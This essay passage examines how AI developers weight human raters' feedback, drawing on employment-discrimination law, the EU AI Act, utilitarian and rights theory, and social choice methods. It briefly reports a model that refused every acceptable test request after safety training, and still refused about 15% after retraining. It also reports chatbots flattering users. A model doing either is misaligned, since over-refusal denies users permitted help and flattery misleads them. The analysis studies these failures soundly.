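A 2025 OpenAI study had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four answers to each prompt rather than propose rules. On average, they agreed about 80% of the time with a model that applied OpenAI's Model Spec. Because that model had also learned from human preferences, the figure may overstate how well the written Spec matches public opinion. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

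OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec, which its staff then adopted, deferred or rejected. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants*, the company deferred a change on erotica for adults and refused to allow tailored political content because of the risk of targeting. OpenAI explains that participants judged individual answers and did not have to consider wider effects such as mass political persuasion.

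In this process, someone has to interpret the ratings as evidence and can reject them. That gives the company a chance to stop a popular prejudice before it becomes a rule, but it also leaves the final decision to a business with commercial interests.

### Giving raters the rules instead

Developers can also put their rules into raters' instructions. Raters can then use their judgment and notice problems nobody foresaw, but they each have to understand and follow the instructions. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some raters favored answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A clearer instruction could prevent that mistake, but only after someone had noticed it.

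The raters who produced the human safety data in the table had spent several months labeling similar requests and had detailed guidelines for scoring answers from 1 to 7. Even so, the first model trained on their data refused every acceptable request in the test. Their instructions called for varied answers but didn't specify how often to include a needless refusal of an acceptable request. Only a third of the acceptable requests had one, so the reward model was trained on too few examples of refusals that deserved a low score. The safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons. After the researchers added refusals by hand, the retrained model still refused about 15% of acceptable requests.

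That failure came mainly from which answers the raters scored, so better judgment alone would not have prevented it. The evidence that instructions can reduce prejudice is weaker. A simple instruction helped in Botelho and colleagues' experiments, but those participants were judging simple jobs, and its effect might wear off over thousands of comparisons between AI answers.

An instruction also can't correct a bias that raters don't recognize. A rater told to ignore dialect may sincerely try and still find the answer in dialect less clear. A developer could measure how much the instruction helps by giving it to a random half of the raters and running a paired audit on both halves. If the penalty for dialect were 0.4 points without the instruction and 0.2 with it, the instruction would have removed half the penalty, and the developer would still have to correct the rest.

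## What the cases share and how far the employment rule carries over

Pan Am, in hiring, and OpenAI, in training ChatGPT, both had to decide whether to act on what other people liked. The table compares the main cases on five questions.

| Case | Does the preference bear on the task? | Who loses if the firm acts on it? | Can anyone detect it? | What does aggregation do? | Who decides on discounting? |
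|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan Am's passengers | Slightly (comfort, not safety) | Male applicants | Yes, passengers stated it | The overall figure hid a reversal in emergencies | Judges |
| Resident who refused Black aides | No | The aides and the resident | Yes, in writing | Nothing to aggregate | Judges |
| Residents who wanted female aides | Yes (intimate care) | Male applicants | Yes | Little | A judge, who allowed it |
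| Women who request women drivers | Partly (safety) | Male drivers, a little | Yes | Little | The companies so far |
| Uber's star ratings | Not if the motive is race | Drivers | Only across many ratings | The average hides it and the cutoff magnifies it | Mostly Uber |
| Home-services ratings | No | Non-white workers | Only across many ratings | Pay brackets magnify it | The company |
| Student ratings | Partly | Some teachers | Yes, using exam results | The average hides it | An arbitrator at Ryerson |
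| Dialect in reward models | Depends on the request | Users who want the dialect | Yes, using paired texts | Training magnifies it | The developer |
| ChatGPT's thumbs | Not if the user wants an honest answer | Users and people close to them | Partly, by asking again later | Training can magnify it | OpenAI |
| Community Notes | No, if the motive is partisan | Readers | Yes, from voting patterns | Bridging reduces it | X |

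The court rulings depended more on whether the preference was relevant to the job than on the harm it caused. Pan Am and the Delaware retirement home both denied jobs to men, but only the men rejected by Pan Am won. Judges thought a worker's sex mattered for bathing residents but not for running an airline.

Whether outsiders can detect a preference also helps explain who decides. A court could rule on a preference that customers stated openly, but when the preference was hidden in ratings, the firm that collected them usually decided alone. Thomas Liu, for example, could not get the data he needed to challenge Uber's decision. The Ryerson arbitrator could step in partly because researchers had already compared student ratings with exam results elsewhere. X publishes the code for Community Notes, so outsiders can at least find its faults.

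AI training is mostly hidden in this way. The developer holds the ratings and the reward model and chooses how strongly training magnifies the result.

### Where developers resemble employers

Like a customer's taste, a rater's judgment has no effect until a company acts on it. The developer decides whom to hire as raters, what to ask them and how strongly to train on their answers. The developer can also exaggerate their preferences. Pan Am turned a 79% preference for stewardesses into a policy of hiring only women, and in the earlier example with β at 0.1, training turned a 60% preference for standard English into 98%.

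Developers often have a weaker excuse than employers. Southwest feared that passengers would leave if it hired men, but a developer loses no business by ignoring a paid rater. Users can leave, however, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were more willing to return to the model that flattered them. Title VII also bound Southwest's competitors, but no similar rule binds a developer's competitors, so a developer that gives up flattery may lose users to them.

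Law professors Katharine Bartlett and Mitu Gulati have proposed a duty that would come closer to covering developers. Firms that already may not discriminate would have an explicit duty to curb discrimination by their customers and not to facilitate it. Bartlett and Gulati argue that privacy and autonomy give customers a right to discriminate. Whitney (2017), in *Markets, Rights, and Discrimination by Customers*, objects that if this right is constitutional, the government may not be able to suppress it indirectly by regulating firms. Whitney cites a case about a roommate-matching website. The Ninth Circuit read the fair housing laws as leaving people free to choose whom they live with, so the website could lawfully help them choose.

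This objection has little force against discounting ratings. A rater whose judgment gets less weight can still hold it, voice it and choose a different chatbot. He has no right to have his taste built into a product that millions of other people use. The objection is stronger when a user adjusts only his own chatbot, which is more like choosing a roommate.

### Where the analogy fails

In the employment cases, customers judged the same person who lost the job. Brenda Chaney could read the assignment sheet and sue. Chatbot raters judge text, so any harm from their ratings falls on other people. A novelist who gets stilted dialogue because raters disliked a dialect never sees the answer she would otherwise have received. If a flattering chatbot tells a man he is right to cut off his brother, the brother doesn't appear in the training data. Developers can't find all the harm by checking whether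 raters judged the answers fairly, so they also have to look at how the trained model affects people.

The strict rule on race doesn't carry over easily either, because a text's features, including its dialect, often matter to its purpose. Always discounting raters' views on dialect would be as crude as always counting them. The better model is the narrow exception for sex, which requires the employer to show that the preference concerns the work itself.

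No US statute plainly governs how developers weight feedback from raters. If an employer screened applicants with a model trained on prejudiced ratings, an applicant could challenge that use under Title VII. But the applicant would need evidence of the model's effects, which only the employer or developer might have.

Employment law does show developers a remedy to avoid. Suppose a developer finds that raters of a certain religion mark down some answers more often than other raters do. It could give less weight to everyone of that religion, but this would unfairly discount raters who don't share the bias. The telemarketing company in *Ferrill* made a similar mistake when it assigned callers by race. The developer can instead measure how each rater treats particular answers, without assuming anything from the rater's religion.

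### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating ratings. Its data rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Developers of these systems must manage how they label, clean and combine training data, and set out what the data should measure, according to *Article 10* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must examine the data for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

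The article seems to cover human ratings used to train a high-risk system, since it mentions annotation and labelling. The duty to state what data should measure addresses a mistake that several of the cases share. A university that had to state in writing whether its surveys measured learning or satisfaction might not have used them to award tenure. The article also stresses biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens when a developer trains a model on users' ratings of its answers.

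But the Act has no rule on whose ratings should count or how much. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk just because many people use it, and general-purpose models have a separate chapter of rules. Flattery that leads someone to start a hopeless business would probably fall outside Article 10.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was the delay in writing technical standards. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to an update that month to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their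 design later changes significantly.

Firms often need sensitive data to find bias, and the same regulation addressed this. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, developers of any AI system or model may, in exceptional cases, process data such as race or religion to detect and correct serious bias. They must show that no other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterward. This could rule out asking raters their religion when a test with paired texts would reveal the same bias.

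A chatbot developer in Europe therefore has less excuse for not looking for bias, but the article creates no obligation to look if the system isn't high-risk. Flake's complaint that US law rewards employers for staying ignorant would apply here too.

### Should some preferences not count at all?

Employers must by law ignore certain customer preferences, but a developer with no such statute to follow needs another reason to discount raters' feedback. Philosophers and economists have debated a similar problem in utilitarianism, which judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences or how happy it makes them, counting each person equally. If a crowd enjoys seeing a minority humiliated, a simple count could favor humiliating the minority.

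The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who refused to count such enjoyment. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that we take account of other people's preferences because we wish them well, and that wishing one person well can't oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of malice. He still counted the malicious person's other preferences.

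Harsanyi also put people's considered preferences ahead of the ones they show in their behavior. This is a reason to discount a thumbs-up given to flattery without accusing the user of malice.

Both steps need someone to judge what people really want or why they want it. Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for him. That is hard to reconcile with letting an official decide that he would want something else if he were better informed. Heath (1988) argued that putting Harsanyi's theory into practice would probably violate one of its own fundamental principles and threaten individual liberty. Malice is also too narrow a test for many ratings, since a passenger who takes off a star because of a driver's accent may bear the driver no ill will.

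In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew the line elsewhere, between personal preferences, about what people get themselves, and external preferences, about what others should get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater. Forty residents want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 would use neither but vote for the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 55 to 45, although more people want the theater for themselves. Dworkin objected that the swimmers' wishes get extra weight because other people favor them. It would be even worse if the 15 voted for the pool because they despised actors.

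Preferences often mix the personal with the external. A white student who wants white classmates is asking for something for himself, but he wants it because of what he thinks of Black people. The nursing-home resident's demand for white aides looks much the same. Dworkin thought voting could not separate the two parts, so he proposed individual rights that a majority cannot override. Written rules for a chatbot can serve the same purpose, because a comparison between two answers doesn't reveal the rater's motives either.

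H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, thought Dworkin's argument about double counting was wrong. In *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), he pointed out that counting the 15 admirers of athletes doesn't count anyone twice. Each of them votes once, and leaving them out means their views count for nothing. Hart also denied that losing such a vote means the community regards the losers as inferior, since they may just be outnumbered. And he thought Dworkin was wrong to make people's liberties depend on whether external preferences are involved, because a minority then has no protection when a majority restricts it purely for its own convenience.

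Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of an imaginary college adviser shows why Hart's last point matters for chatbots. Most of the adviser's users disliked reading about Pell Grants only because it mildly annoyed them. Removing external preferences would therefore change nothing, and the students who need the grants would still lose out.

Dworkin later replied with the example of a woman named Sarah, whose admirers want her preferences to count double. Each admirer has only one vote, but an official who acts on those votes no longer treats Sarah and her neighbors as equals. Hart seems right about the swimming pool, and Dworkin seems right about Sarah. That suggests excluding fewer preferences than Dworkin first proposed, only those that certain people should count for less, which would include the racist's vote but not the sports fan's.

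The political theorist Robert Goodin called removing such preferences "laundering preferences", in a 1986 essay with that title. He meant cleaning preferences before adding them up, which is the reverse of laundering bias. Goodin distinguished filters on inputs from filters on outputs. Dropping a prejudiced rating filters an input, while a rule against insulting answers filters an output. If only outputs are filtered, the prejudice stays in the reward model and can affect any answer the rule doesn't cover.

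Goodin argued that we count people's preferences because we respect people, so we have no reason to count a preference that denies others the same respect. He also thought people have more than one set of preferences and may use more ethical preferences in public decisions than in private ones. A rater who knows that certain accents irritate him might be glad for a developer to ignore that irritation. That makes laundering less paternalistic, at least for raters who would agree to it.

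### The case for equal weight

In AI training, a company usually operates these filters, and it has products to sell and employees with political opinions. If most of its staff regard a common view about immigration or gender as prejudice, they can remove it from the ratings and call this quality control. Users would see a chatbot that shared the company's politics, but not the filtering behind it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers could abuse the power to correct ratings by removing inconvenient feedback.

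Judges who override customers' preferences apply a law that elected representatives passed, they publish their reasons, and a higher court can reverse them. A developer that discounts a rating is usually under none of these constraints. The developer may also be wrong. People have often mistaken an unpopular moral view for a defect in those who held it, and a company that had removed that view from its training data would be less likely to discover its mistake.

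A developer who counts everyone equally doesn't have to judge anybody's motives. In social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, this equal treatment is called anonymity. The result must stay the same if two voters swap ballots, so no voter can have more weight than another. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats equal weight for raters as part of training an AI system democratically. Conitzer and colleagues are less sure that this norm carries over from elections, because some raters have more experience and others may just repeat what someone else thinks.

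The argument is strongest on contested moral and political questions, where a company has no special knowledge and its staff may be unrepresentative. It is weaker on factual questions, since it is fair to give a pharmacist's view of a dosage more weight than a layman's.

Even on contested questions, weighting raters equally may not give equal weight to the people the chatbot affects. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, probably because labor there is cheap, and that the company selected raters who agreed with its researchers. Giving each member of such a group an equal vote is not very democratic. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters to represent everyone affected, the way organizers choose citizens' assemblies, or letting those people elect representatives. If the sample is still lopsided, a developer may have to give more weight to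 raters from underrepresented groups.

Equal votes also don't settle the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, which reward models approximate, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, C has the fewest first choices and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. These results form a circle, which the method breaks by ignoring the narrowest win, so B wins. The three methods pick different winners even though they all count every voter equally.

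Ordinary training choices can also take away a rater's influence. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers keep only the majority's verdict on each pair of answers, so the data don't record the preference of even a 49% minority. They also describe a proof that some simple reward models can rank an answer below another that every rater likes less. This can happen because one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the others better may require getting that pair wrong.

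A developer therefore can't avoid value judgments by weighting every rating equally. Equal weight is still a fair default on contested values, because the developer then has to justify each departure from it. Mishra proposes that developers publish the rule they use to combine ratings. If they also published which preferences they discount and why, critics could check whether they were labeling opinions they dislike as "prejudice".

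### A joke about a religion

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about the founder of a religion. The developer has two candidates, a sharp joke that mocks the founder's miracles and a gentle one about the length of his sermons. In one country, 80% of raters prefer the sharp joke, but in another, where the religion is more widely practiced, 20% do.

If 60% of the raters live in the first country, the sharp joke wins 56% of comparisons. With β at 0.1 and an even split before training, the chatbot would tell it 92% of the time. If only 40% of the raters live there, the chatbot would tell it 8% of the time. Moving part of a rating contract from one country to the other therefore reverses the chatbot's behavior, even though every rater has equal weight in both cases. A defender of equal weight would say the developer should first decide whom the raters represent. Current users are the obvious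 choice, but they may not include people who stopped using the chatbot because it offended them.

The philosophers' filters require knowing each rater's reasons. Among those who picked the sharp joke, one may admire its wit and another may enjoy seeing believers humiliated. Harsanyi would ignore the second rater's enjoyment. Among those who rejected it, one believer may find it painful to read, and another may want nobody to read it. A third rater may have no religion but think believers deserve better. Dworkin's original test would discount the last two because they are concerned with what other people read. Hart objected to this kind of result, which discounts the believers' allies along with the would-be censors.

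A single comparison can't tell these raters apart, but the developer could ask them whether they would want this joke if they had asked for one, and whether the chatbot should tell it to someone else who asks. The answers would roughly separate personal from external preferences, but they wouldn't show how strongly anyone feels. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that one comparison per rater can't distinguish a population that barely cares from one split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per rater can distinguish them under certain conditions.

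Even if developers knew how strongly people feel, they would still have to choose what to aim for. In Halpern and colleagues' example, one answer is worth 2 points to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. A developer who multiplies the two halves' scores instead gets 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, and so prefers the first, which nobody minds much. Multiplying would favor the gentle joke, but doing so for every request could make a chatbot's humor bland.

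The developer doesn't have to give every user the same joke. Mishra draws on the economist Amartya Sen's theorem about conflicts between private choices and what everyone prefers, and Sen's reasoning fits this case well. Suppose the chatbot can show the sharp joke to a devout user, to an irreverent user or to neither.

- The devout user would most like neither of them to see it. If someone must, he would rather see it himself than let the irreverent user enjoy it.
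- The irreverent user would most like the devout user to see it. Failing that, he wants to see it himself.

If each user controls his own screen, the irreverent user sees the joke and the devout user doesn't. Yet both would prefer that only the devout user see it. Respecting each person's private choice therefore conflicts with a preference they share. The conflict arises only because each cares about what is on the other's screen. If the developer ignores those external preferences, the conflict disappears, and each user gets what he wants for himself.

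This is a good argument for following the user's request when nobody else is affected, whichever country they live in. Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree. But national chatbots would serve religious minorities badly, because a believer in the first country would get the sharp joke by default. A setting for each user avoids that, although Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can reinforce people's existing views.

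Ratings still matter when the user hasn't expressed a preference. If someone asks only for "a joke", the developer has to decide whether it should involve religion, and weighting the ratings of a representative sample equally is a reasonable guide. A user who asks for twenty jokes about Sikhs to send to a Sikh coworker has a clear preference, but the coworker will have to read them, and raters who find the jokes funny can't consent on the coworker's behalf.
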